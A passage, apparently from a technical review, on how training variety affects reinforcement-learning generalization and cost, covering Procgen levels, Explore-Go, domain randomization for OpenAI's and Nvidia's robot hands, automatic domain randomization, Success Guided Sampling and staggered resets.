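Three games are a small sample, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) built Procgen, a collection of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. It includes a revised CoinRun and games in which the agent digs for diamonds, fires cannonballs at pirate ships or crosses a busy road. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game.

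Small training sets led to large generalization gaps in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. As in the platform game and the mazes, the return on the training levels rose in many of these games once the set passed a certain size. This is further evidence that adding levels doesn't always hurt performance in training, although the pattern didn't appear in every game.

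Extremely narrow training could prevent learning altogether. For eight of the games, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on a single hard level where an agent acting at random would almost never earn a reward. Its average return was zero in all eight games after 200 million steps. A full set of levels includes easier ones that supply early rewards, as starts near the goal did for the robot arms. But the hard levels were hand-picked and the experiment tested only exploration, so it doesn't establish that a broadly trained agent would solve them.

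Narrow training can also look more successful than it is. In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues had agents play the levels in a fixed order, moving on only after completing each one. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels.

Network size mattered in Procgen too. Larger networks learned faster on the full range of levels and did better on unseen ones, while the small network from the CoinRun experiment almost completely failed to train. An engineer who tested only that network would have greatly overestimated how much variety slows learning.

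Results also depended on the algorithm. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of DQN, at first learned nothing useful from the full range of levels. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the variety made its gradients too noisy, so they averaged the gradients of eight parallel workers, and performance improved greatly. This is some of the better evidence for the gradient-noise explanation of slow learning, but it isn't conclusive, because combining workers also makes each batch more varied, which could reduce interference between levels. Even after the change, PPO was more consistent than Rainbow across the 16 games, though Rainbow did much better in several.

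#### Later use of the benchmarks

Training on thousands of levels took too much computation for routine comparisons, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 levels and 200 million steps, or 200 levels and 25 million steps for an easier version. Later researchers largely kept these settings. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition that added four new games to test the entries. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports significant gaps for PPO in all 16 games. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trains on 500 CoinRun levels but tests on harder ones, so its test measures transfer to greater difficulty as well as to new levels.

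The figures of 4,000 and 10,000 levels come from PPO with networks from 2018 and 2019. A deeper network alone cut the number of levels needed on CoinRun to about a quarter, so these figures are a poor guide to how many levels an agent built in 2025 or 2026 would need. The finding that more levels can raise the training score is less likely to become outdated, because one clear case is enough to refute the claim that adding levels always hurts training performance.

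### Reachable and unreachable states

Random actions can also add variety to training without adding levels. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. This improved results on unseen levels more than any of the standard methods they tried for reducing memorization, such as randomly switching off parts of the network. But it slowed learning, and they doubled the training to 512 million steps.

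Random actions take the agent to places in its training levels that a good player would never visit. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) asked why practice in such places should help. They call a state *reachable* if some sequence of actions has a nonzero probability of leading to it from at least one training start, and *unreachable* otherwise.

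The experiments used a small grid world of four rooms connected by doorways. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward, and earns a reward of 1 at the goal. It can walk to any square, but it can't move the goal or the doorways. A test that changes only the agent's starting position and direction therefore begins in a reachable state, while a test with new doorways begins in an unreachable one. Similarly, a robot trained only at friction 0.8 can't reach a state with friction 0.3, though the grid-world agent can see the doorways and adjust its route.

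A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state is guaranteed to do well from every reachable start, even if it is only a lookup table with an entry for each state. To succeed from an unreachable start, the network must apply what it has learned to states it could never have practised.

#### Forty training starts

Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN on 40 starts for 500,000 steps. The probability of a random action fell steadily from 100% to 1% over the first 50,000 to 500,000 steps, depending on the version. This works out to a share of random actions over the whole run of about 6% to about 50%. The replay buffer kept every step, so the extra variety from random actions stayed available for learning until the end.

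More exploration left performance on the 40 training starts mostly unchanged, but it increased the share of reachable states in which the policy acted optimally and improved results on 40 new reachable starts and 40 unreachable ones. Each result is an average over 100 runs, so the trend is fairly reliable for this small world. In the four-cell comparison, this is a gain in robustness with almost no loss of nominal performance.

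The benefit depended on keeping the stored experience varied. When training continued to a million steps, good but repetitive play filled more and more of the buffer, and test performance began to decline. Sampling evenly across the different states and actions in the buffer prevented the decline and gave better test results. But this version learned slightly more slowly and did a little worse on the training starts.

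Weltevrede and colleagues then tested which part of the network held the benefit. They froze the early layers of trained agents, replaced the later ones, and trained the replacements only on narrow experience from good play. The agents recovered most of their original skill, including the advantage on unseen starts that came from diverse practice. Diverse experience had evidently produced better internal features in the early layers.

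### Explore-Go

Varying exploration in this way suits algorithms with a replay buffer, but PPO has to learn from experience collected by its current policy. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by changing where learning begins in each episode. The method draws a whole number $k$ at random between 0 and a maximum $K$. For the first $k$ steps, a separate exploration policy ignores the reward and tries to reach varied states. The main agent then takes over, treats the current state as the start of its episode, and learns only from the steps that follow.

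Explore-Go widens the start-state distribution without needing new levels or a simulator that can place the agent anywhere. Domain randomization, by contrast, usually adds conditions that the agent couldn't have reached by acting.

An experiment on a cross-shaped grid shows why the extra starts can help in unseen levels. Each of four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent on a different arm of the cross, with the goal in the centre. On the shortest paths, the colour perfectly predicts the right move, so the agent can learn "on blue, go down" without using its position. Ordinary PPO solved all four levels but often failed on a white background. With Explore-Go, the agent saw each colour on every arm, so colour no longer predicted the right move. This agent learned more slowly than with ordinary PPO but reached similar training performance and did much better on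 the white background.

Results on Procgen were weaker. Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO on 200 levels of each game, with up to 200 exploration steps per episode. Test performance did not differ significantly in 11 of the 16 games, looked better in three and looked slightly worse in two. With only five runs per game, even those five differences are uncertain. In the three games that seemed to benefit, other objects move by themselves, so an agent that hardly moves while exploring still ends up in varied situations. This supports the researchers' suspicion that the exploration policy was too weak in the other games.

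Learning was also slower in several games. The exploration steps count towards the training budget, but the main agent never trains on them. If $K$ is 50, exploration takes 25 steps per episode on average, and an agent that then needs 25 steps to reach its goal discards half of its experience. Explore-Go loses this experience because it reaches varied starting states by exploring. A simulator that places the agent directly in such states avoids the loss.

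### Errors in the value estimates

Later in 2024, in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues identified another possible drawback of wider training. They added a small fraction of random moves to DQN's replay buffer in the four-room world. Training performance hardly changed and test performance improved slightly, but the agent's value estimates became less accurate on average across the reachable states.

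DQN learns the value $Q(s,a)$ of action $a$ in state $s$ by moving its estimate towards a target,

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. The target is only as good as the estimate for $s'$. Suppose a random move brings the agent to one step from the goal, where the true value is 1, but the network's estimate is 0.4. With $\gamma=0.99$, the target for that move is about 0.4 when it should be 0.99. If the agent goes on to the goal, it soon corrects the estimate. If it wanders off again, the error remains and can spread to the states before it.

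Wrong targets can also harm performance in new levels. Varied states weaken accidental correlations, such as the one between colour and movement, but the network may learn new ones to fit wrong values.

Explore-Go reduces this problem because the main agent acts from the states that exploration reaches and sees what its own choices lead to. Weltevrede and colleagues compared it with two other ways of exploring in the four-room world, using 200 training levels, 200 unreachable test levels and 20 runs of 8 million steps. One used 50 parallel workers that explored with different intensity throughout training, and the other was ordinary DQN with much more exploration. The parallel workers covered more of the state-action space than Explore-Go but had larger value errors and worse test results. DQN with more exploration also had worse test results than Explore-Go and was less sample-efficient.

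A more direct check is to add Explore-Go's discarded exploration steps to the replay buffer. The agent then trained on more data from the same episodes, but its value errors rose and its test performance fell. Weltevrede and colleagues say their results don't fully isolate value error as the cause. Adding the steps changes both the mix of states in the buffer and the accuracy of the targets.

The benefits and drawbacks of Explore-Go varied between algorithms and tasks, as the table shows. In these experiments, DQN and PPO received the same number of environment steps with and without Explore-Go. APPO is a version of PPO that collects experience asynchronously, and RAD is SAC with randomly cropped images.

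| Task | Algorithm | Training conditions | Effect on unseen conditions | Reported cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | DQN | 200 levels | Better | Lower sample efficiency |
| Four rooms | PPO | 200 levels | Better | Lower sample efficiency and training performance |
| First-person labyrinth | APPO with memory | 4 goal positions | Better | Similar training performance |
| Finger and reaching tasks, numerical readings | SAC | 5 starting set-ups | Slight gain, possibly chance | Not specified |
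| Finger and reaching tasks, images | RAD | 30 starting set-ups | Clearly better on the finger task | Not specified |

In the labyrinth, the agent had to find a vest that could be in any of 14 places during testing. Training performance stayed about the same with Explore-Go, even though exploration could take up to 200 of an episode's 525 steps. In the four-room world, however, PPO's training performance fell, so the method's effect on training varies between tasks. Most of these tasks involve reaching a place or a position, and Explore-Go may work less well on other kinds.

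Explore-Go widened the range of starting states and made value estimates more accurate than ordinary DQN's, so wider starts don't inevitably make these estimates worse. The errors grew when extra states entered the training data without enough experience of what the agent's own policy would do there. PPO discards old experience and acts from every start it receives, so this mechanism is unlikely to explain much of the slowdown when PPO trains with varied starts or physics.

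### Levels and parameter ranges

Experiments with levels can change the number of training conditions without changing their range. A hundred CoinRun levels and ten thousand come from the same generator, so any difference in test scores has to come from how many levels the agent trained on. When Hamed and colleagues widened the range of body masses, the conditions became both more varied and more extreme. Their simulator also drew new values from a continuous range, so agents had no small set of conditions to memorize. Such an experiment can't measure how many separate conditions an agent needs before it learns a general skill.

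Parameter sweeps, however, measure how far a test is from the nominal task. A body 30% too heavy is further from nominal than one 10% too heavy, and an engineer can compare both figures with the uncertainty about a real robot's mass. There is no similar scale for the difference between two mazes. Level-based tests also usually draw their levels from the training distribution, so a small gap between training and test performance doesn't show that the agent would cope with conditions outside that distribution. CoinRun's three difficulty settings allow only a coarse test of whether it would.

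Friction and mass can also be hidden from the agent, so parameter sweeps are better suited to measuring conservatism than experiments that vary visible levels. An agent that sees the maze can choose a route for that maze and doesn't need one that is acceptable in every maze. The small nominal losses in CoinRun and the gains in other games are therefore not evidence that a robot without a friction sensor would keep its full speed after training on many floors.

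Neither kind of experiment separates the effect of variety from the effect of easier conditions. Adding levels usually adds easy ones, just as widening the range of a robot arm's starting positions may place it nearer its goal. Separating the two effects would require training sets with different numbers of levels but the same mix of difficulties. CoinRun's generator could produce them, since it assigns each level a difficulty from 1 to 3. Cobbe and colleagues drew the three difficulties equally often and noted that matching difficulty to the agent's current skill might make training more efficient. Prioritized Level Replay uses a related idea, favouring levels from which the agent can still learn.

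## Large robot-training projects: the size of the cost and attempts to lower it

Most of the experiments on walking robots, physics and game levels gave narrow and wide training the same amount of experience and compared the resulting scores. OpenAI's work on a robot hand instead measured how much experience each needed to reach the same score. Wide training needed about 33 times as much as narrow training. Later projects have made simulated experience much easier to generate, and some have tried to reduce the amount needed by choosing more carefully which conditions the agent practises in.

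### A robot hand that turns a block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) taught a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation. The hand got a new target as soon as the block was close enough to the current one. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. The score was the number of targets reached.

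The policy trained with PPO, entirely in simulation, under three groups of variation. The first varied physical properties, including mass (0.5 to 1.5 times its usual value), friction (0.7 to 1.3 times) and joint damping (0.3 to 3 times). The second added noise to the policy's observations. The third imitated effects missing from the simulator, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions and tracking markers that briefly disappear.

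The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task without any variation, and about 100 years to reach the same performance with all the variation. OpenAI's computers generated about 2 years of experience per hour, so the two runs took about 1.5 and 50 hours.

The learning curves show each policy's performance in the environment it trained in, so the factor of 33 reflects both slower learning and a harder test. If both policies had been tested in the unvaried simulator, the broad one would probably have needed fewer than 100 years to match the narrow one. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained only one policy per setting, though they noticed almost no instability between runs in general.

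Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute the vast majority of training time to learning to cope with different physical dynamics. Training without observation noise was still much slower than training without any variation.

### Which kinds of variation the real hand needed

They then left out one group of variation at a time and ran each resulting policy ten times on the real hand. The table shows how many targets in a row each policy reached. In the last two rows, cameras replaced the more precise markers for tracking the block.

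| Variation in training | Tracking | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Markers | 18.8 | 13 |
| All except observation noise | Markers | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| All except physics | Markers | 3.5 | 2 |
| All except unmodelled effects | Markers | 3.5 | 2 |
| None | Markers | 1.1 | 0 |
| All | Cameras | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| All except observation noise | Cameras | 5.9 | 3.5 |

The policy trained without variation learned the simulated task in 3 years of simulated experience but was almost useless on the real hand, where it reached no targets in six of its ten trials. Leaving out only the physics variations or only the unmodelled effects was nearly as harmful as leaving out all variation. The benefits of the groups of variations therefore don't simply add up, and a designer who tested each group alone might have concluded that none of them helped much.

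Observation noise mattered less with markers, which measure the block's position very precisely, than with cameras. This fits the theoretical advice to randomize what is uncertain about the real robot.

Andrychowicz and colleagues alternated the five marker-tracked policies on the same robot, so wear on the hand can't explain the differences between them. But scores for a single policy ranged from 1 to 50, so the gap between medians of 13 and 8.5 could easily be chance. The gap between 13 and 2 is much less likely to be, because the best of ten trials without physics variation reached 7 targets, and six of the ten trials with full variation beat that.

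Full variation didn't close the gap to reality. The same policy's median was 50 in simulation, the highest possible score.

#### Memory

The hand experiments also test the theory of hidden conditions, which predicts that a policy without memory will be too cautious. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared their recurrent policy with one that sees only the current observation. When nothing varied in the simulator, the two learned equally fast and performed equally well. When everything varied, the recurrent policy did better in simulation, and its median on the real hand was 13, against 3.5 for the other policy. After the recurrent policy had handled a block for five seconds, the researchers could predict from its memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

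This comparison is closer to a controlled test of memory than Packer and colleagues' results with RL², where the recurrent networks were hard to train even on fixed physics. The real trials of the different networks took place at different times, so the state of the hand may have contributed to the difference in their results. The simulated comparison doesn't have this problem.

### What parallel simulation changes

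OpenAI collected a century of practice in two days by simulating many robot hands at once on 384 machines with 16 processor cores each, while eight graphics processors updated the policy. This set-up learned to reach 20 targets in a row about 5.5 times faster than one with an eighth of the hardware. If the amount of simulation rose in proportion to the hardware, the larger set-up needed about 1.5 times as much experience. Doubling the hardware again made training about 1.8 times faster, and further increases helped less. Parallel simulation saves time but is slightly less sample-efficient.

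A faster simulator doesn't by itself change the factor of 33. If the simulator ran a hundred times faster, training without variation would take about a minute and training with full variation about half an hour, but most engineers would accept the extra 29 minutes to get a working robot. Training on a real robot can't be sped up this way, so the same ratio would rule out training with full variation there.

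Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, repeated the block task at the chip maker Nvidia with a cheaper, four-fingered hand, and moved the physics simulation onto graphics processors as well. Eight of these processors simulated about 131,000 hands. Together they produced 700,000 frames per second, and 60 frames make up one second of simulated time. Over 32 hours, this amounts to

$$\frac{32\times3600\times700{,}000}{60}\approx1.3\times10^{9}\text{ seconds}\approx 42\text{ years}$$

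Each simulated hand moved at less than a tenth of real speed and practised for only about three hours, but there were enough hands to make up for their slowness.

Handa and colleagues' training generated about 1.3 years of experience per hour, slower than OpenAI's 2 years per hour in 2018, but it was cheaper because eight graphics processors replaced a room full of machines. The drop in total experience from 100 years to 42 does not show that randomization had become less demanding, because the two projects used different hands, simulators and rewards. Handa and colleagues also varied the conditions for all their policies, so there is no run with a narrow training distribution to compare with.

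Training times have continued to fall, and a 2025 paper is titled *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. A short training run can still involve a great deal of experience. For example, 4,000 simulated robots, each moving at ten times real speed, would collect more than a year of practice in 15 minutes.

### Automatic domain randomization

In the 2018 project, the researchers chose fixed ranges by hand, which took repeated trials on the real robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced this with *automatic domain randomization* (ADR), which widens each range as the policy improves.

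1. Every parameter, such as friction, starts at a single value measured on the real robot, so training begins in one environment.
2. In most episodes, the simulator draws every parameter uniformly from its current range.
3. In the remaining episodes, it picks one parameter at random and sets it to the lowest or highest value of its range. It draws all the others as usual.
4. It records how many targets the policy reaches in these edge episodes, separately for each edge.
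5. Once an edge has enough results, the algorithm averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the edge moves outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, the edge moves inwards. The algorithm then clears the results for that edge and starts collecting again.

In Handa and colleagues' version, 40% of the simulated hands run edge episodes. After 256 episodes at an edge, the range widens if the policy averaged more than 20 targets in a row and narrows if it averaged fewer than 5. Suppose the upper edge for the hand's friction is 1.2 times normal. If the policy averages 23 targets at that friction, the edge moves up, but if it averages 12, the edge stays where it is. During training, the range for the hand's friction grew from 0.8–1.2 to 0.54–1.58, and the range for the block's friction grew from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.60. The highest probability of a delayed action rose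 from 5% to 31%.

Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall width by the average logarithm of the ranges,

$$\mathcal H=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the edges of range $i$. Doubling every range adds about 0.69. The formula doesn't measure difficulty, because doubling the range of friction may be much harder for the policy than doubling the range of sensor noise.

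Like Kumar and colleagues' delayed noise, ADR lets the agent learn the basic movement before the conditions vary much. It also avoids most conditions that are still too hard for the agent. Akkaya and colleagues also hoped that ADR would make the agent learn to adjust its behaviour during an episode, because they suspected that a network with memory can't store a separate solution for every environment once there are enough of them.

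#### Comparison with fixed ranges

Handa and colleagues listed OpenAI's results on the block task beside their own. The table's figures for the four-fingered hand were calculated from the individual scores of 30 trials over three days. The two hands' means aren't comparable because OpenAI stopped its trials at 50 targets and Handa and colleagues did not.

| Hand and ranges | Training time | Mean | Median |
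|---|---|---|---|
| Five fingers, 2018, fixed ranges | 50 hours | 18.8 | 13 |
| Five fingers, 2019, ADR, large | About 14 days | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Five fingers, 2019, ADR, larger | Several months | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Five fingers, 2019, ADR, largest | Several months | 32.0 | 42 |
| Four fingers, fixed ranges | 34 hours | 12.2 | 10 |
| Four fingers, ADR | 60 hours | 25.1 | 17 |

On OpenAI's robot hand, only the widest version of ADR clearly beat the fixed ranges used the year before, and it took months to train. The version that trained for two weeks did no better than a policy that had trained for two days. OpenAI had also changed its simulator and network between the two projects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ADR.

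The comparison on the four-fingered hand is cleaner. ADR roughly doubled the mean score, and its policies could free the block from positions where policies trained with fixed ranges sometimes got stuck. But the ADR policy trained for nearly twice as long, so some of its lead may come from the extra training. Handa and colleagues also found that the best policy with fixed ranges moved slightly more smoothly. The ADR policies tended to close their fingers around the block, which hid it from the cameras.

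These results show that more training with ADR can increase robustness, but not that ADR needs less experience than well-chosen fixed ranges to reach a given level of robustness. Testing that would require training with both methods until they reached the same score under the same conditions, then comparing the number of steps.

For the harder task of solving a Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues' policy accumulated about 13,000 years of experience over several months. The researchers kept improving the simulator, the algorithm and the network during training, so this total reflects the changing project more than what the task requires. They rarely restarted from scratch, because that would have lost weeks or months of progress. When they wanted a different network, they first trained it to imitate the old one. Long training therefore also adds time and computation to every later design change,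 and this extra work is not included in a count of steps in the final run.

ADR tests a policy by setting one parameter at a time to the edge of its range, so a policy may pass with a very heavy block and with a very slippery one, yet fail when the block is both. Handa and colleagues found that the outcome can depend on the order in which the ranges grow, and that ADR may improve the policy on one parameter at the expense of another. ADR also samples uniformly within the ranges, so it keeps training on conditions that the policy mastered long ago.

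### Success Guided Sampling

The method in *A Balanced Data Diet*, *Success Guided Sampling* (SGS), keeps a record for each individual training case instead of each edge of a range. A case is a combination of start state, goal and surroundings. Before training, SGS draws a fixed list of cases, 32,768 for each assembly task and 104,000 for a four-legged robot that crosses 13 kinds of terrain. It remembers the last 100 outcomes for every case, and the share of successes among them is the case's success rate $p_i$. The case then receives the weight

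$$w_i=(p_i+\epsilon)^{\kappa t}\,(1-p_i+\epsilon)^{\kappa(1-t)}$$

The designer sets the target success rate $t$, at which the weight is highest, and $\kappa$, which controls how quickly the weight falls on either side. A tiny number $\epsilon$ keeps the weight above zero, so the agent occasionally retries cases that it has always failed. The probability of drawing a case is proportional to $(w_i+\epsilon)^{1/T}$. These experiments use $T=2$, which takes the square root and so weakens the preference for high-weight cases.

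For assembly, $t=0.5$, $\kappa=1$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$. A case that the arm solves half the time gets

$$w=0.5001^{0.5}\times0.5001^{0.5}=0.5001$$

and the square root of $w+\epsilon$ is about 0.71. A case that the arm has never solved has $w\approx0.01$, and the square root is about 0.10. The arm therefore practises the half-solved case seven times as often. A case that it always solves gets the same low weight as one that it never solves.

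Suppose the arm always succeeds in 60% of the cases, never in 30%, and half the time in the remaining 10%. Uniform sampling would devote 10% of the episodes to the half-solved cases, while SGS with these settings would devote 44%. With the sharper settings for the four-legged robot ($t=0.66$, $\kappa=5$, $\epsilon=10^{-8}$), it would devote about 99%.

SGS changed which cases it sampled as the robot improved. On one terrain made of floating islands, it sampled all the cases about equally at first. Halfway through training, it concentrated on jumps between islands of the same height, and later on cases with a much higher pillar in the middle.

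*Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR), a 2021 method first developed for choosing levels, selects cases by surprise instead of success. In *A Balanced Data Diet*, it favours cases where the outcome differed most from the critic's prediction, and adds a bonus for cases it hasn't drawn recently. A wrong prediction means the critic can still learn from the case, but the policy may have no chance of solving it.

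#### Results on assembly and walking

The table compares success rates in percent after training with each method. The Franka and the UR5e are two models of robot arm.

| Task | Simulated robots | Uniform | PLR | SGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut and bolt, Franka | 1 million | 6 | 5 | 70 |
| Nut and bolt, UR5e | 256,000 | 49 | 60 | 90 |
| Rod in hole, UR5e | 256,000 | About 98 | About 98 | About 98 |
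| Rectangular peg in hole, UR5e | 64,000 | 92 | 84 | 93 |
| Twist-lock connector, UR5e | 64,000 | 83 | 81 | 84 |

On the 13 terrains, SGS reached 73% with a million robots, compared with 54% for PLR. On the rod task, SGS already succeeded with 32,000 robots, while uniform sampling and PLR had no success.

In the Franka experiment, the three methods could draw on the same range of cases and used the same number of robots and policy updates. The test cases came from the whole range, so SGS couldn't gain by neglecting hard ones. The 64-point gap between SGS and uniform sampling must therefore come from how the methods divided practice among cases.

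This suggests that much of the extra training that uniform wide sampling requires goes to cases that the agent has already mastered or can't yet solve. Such waste is especially likely in these tasks, because nearly all the reward comes at the end of a successful episode. A walking robot that earns reward at every step should waste less of its training.

### Does wasted practice explain the cost?

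If wasted practice is the main problem, uniform sampling should eventually catch up when useful cases are common enough or there is enough practice. It does on the easier insertion tasks. Even if only a small share of its episodes are useful, running it on 256,000 robots can provide enough of them. In the Franka and terrain experiments, the number of policy updates stayed fixed as the number of robots grew, so more robots also meant more total experience. If the rod experiment followed the same rule, uniform sampling needed up to eight times as much experience as SGS to succeed there. Nobody has shown that uniform sampling would catch up on the nut and bolt with the Franka, where it was still at 6% with a million robots.

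Choosing cases of medium difficulty isn't always enough. Sampling for Learnability, an earlier method, ranks cases by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, so it also favors cases where the agent succeeds half the time. In the terrain experiment with 32,000 robots, the success rate with this method peaked at 42% and then declined as training continued. With SGS, it reached 49% and kept improving. SGS updates its estimates of success rates after every episode and never excludes a case completely, which may protect skills that the robot has already learned. The experiment didn't test these differences separately.

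More variety also helped SGS. Doubling the start and goal positions on each piece of terrain from 10 to 20 raised its success rate from 38% to 49%, but doubling them again to 40 didn't raise it further. With a good sampler, a larger set of cases doesn't have to slow learning.

#### Staggered resets

Large parallel runs can also waste experience for a reason unrelated to difficulty. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that PPO often updates the policy after only a few steps of each episode. In their cube-stacking task, an episode has 100 steps and an update follows every 8. If all the robots start together, one update uses only the opening steps, in which the arms reach for the cube, the next uses only the 8 steps after that, and so on. The opening steps return about 13 updates later, and by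 then the policy may have forgotten part of what it learned about them.

*Staggered resets* fix this by starting the robots at different times, so every batch contains all stages of the task. On cube stacking, this cut the steps needed to reach 75% success from 36 million to 16 million, and the training time from 26 minutes to 17. The benefit shrank quickly as each update covered more steps. With 16 steps per update, the two methods needed almost the same experience, and with 64 there was no difference.

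Bharthulwar and colleagues tested six robot tasks with ten runs each. Staggering made learning faster or more stable on all of them except humanoid walking, where the robots get out of step anyway because they fall at unpredictable times. It also helped a different algorithm on two robot-hand tasks, even though conditions in those tasks already varied widely.

Staggering when the robots begin only changes how the same kinds of experience are mixed, without favouring any start state or level of difficulty, yet on one task it saved more than half of the steps. Mastered and impossible cases therefore can't account for all the waste in large parallel runs. On cube stacking, ordinary PPO stopped getting faster beyond about 1,000 robots, while the staggered version continued to improve with more than 6,000. An engineer who saw ordinary PPO level off like this in a run with wide starts might blame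 the wide starts, when the cause was that all the robots had begun together.

Wide start states also have a small advantage unrelated to robustness. In an artificial task with a chain of levels, Bharthulwar and colleagues found that drawing the starting level at random slightly improved ordinary training because it put the robots partly out of step with one another, though deliberately staggering them worked much better.

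#### Hidden physics

None of this directly explains the factor of 33 for OpenAI's hand. SGS varied start states, goals and terrains, which the robot can largely observe. OpenAI's hand had to handle blocks whose weight and friction it couldn't observe, so part of its training went into learning to identify those conditions. Better sampling can give the policy more practice at this, but the policy still has to learn it. Measuring how much of the 100 years was wasted would require training the same hand with the same ranges under both uniform and adaptive sampling.

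### Limits of the figures

The best-known number, the 33-fold increase, comes from one training run for each setting. The SGS results come from three runs at each scale, and some of its tests of individual settings used only two. A gap as large as 70% against 6% is unlikely to be luck, but gaps of a few points on the easier tasks mean very little. The uncertainty is greater on real hardware, where Handa and colleagues found that policies trained with identical randomization but different random seeds performed quite differently on the robot hand. OpenAI's comparison of variation groups tests only one policy per row, so the differences between rows may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

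The numbers also depend on the simulator's settings and the robot arm. For the rod task, *A Balanced Data Diet* reports that training was stable when the friction coefficient of the gripper's pads was 2, but not when it was 0.5, 1 or 1.5. OmniReset had used 100, which made grasping easy to learn but also allowed grasps that are impossible in reality. With the nut and bolt, uniform sampling reached 49% on the UR5e and 6% on the Franka, although the Franka run used four times as many robots. The researchers attribute much of this difference to how the arms are controlled. The UR5e's policy directs the gripper itself, while the Franka's has to coordinate every joint. A ratio between two samplers measured on one arm may therefore not hold on another.

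Success in simulation does not always carry over to real robots, where wide training is meant to make policies robust. The camera-based policy for the nut and bolt succeeded in 89% of simulated attempts but only 38% of 48 real ones. For a gear that had to mesh with its neighbours, the success rates were 96% in simulation and 94% in reality.

Successful projects are also more likely to be published than failures. A team can report that a policy needed 100 years of experience only if the policy eventually learned the task, so the published figures probably understate how much training a new project should expect to need. These papers do mention some failures. Andrychowicz and colleagues couldn't get more than a few rotations in a row with a ball instead of a block. They also had trouble training a policy from scratch with the wrist locked, and had to start from one that had already learned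 with a moving wrist.
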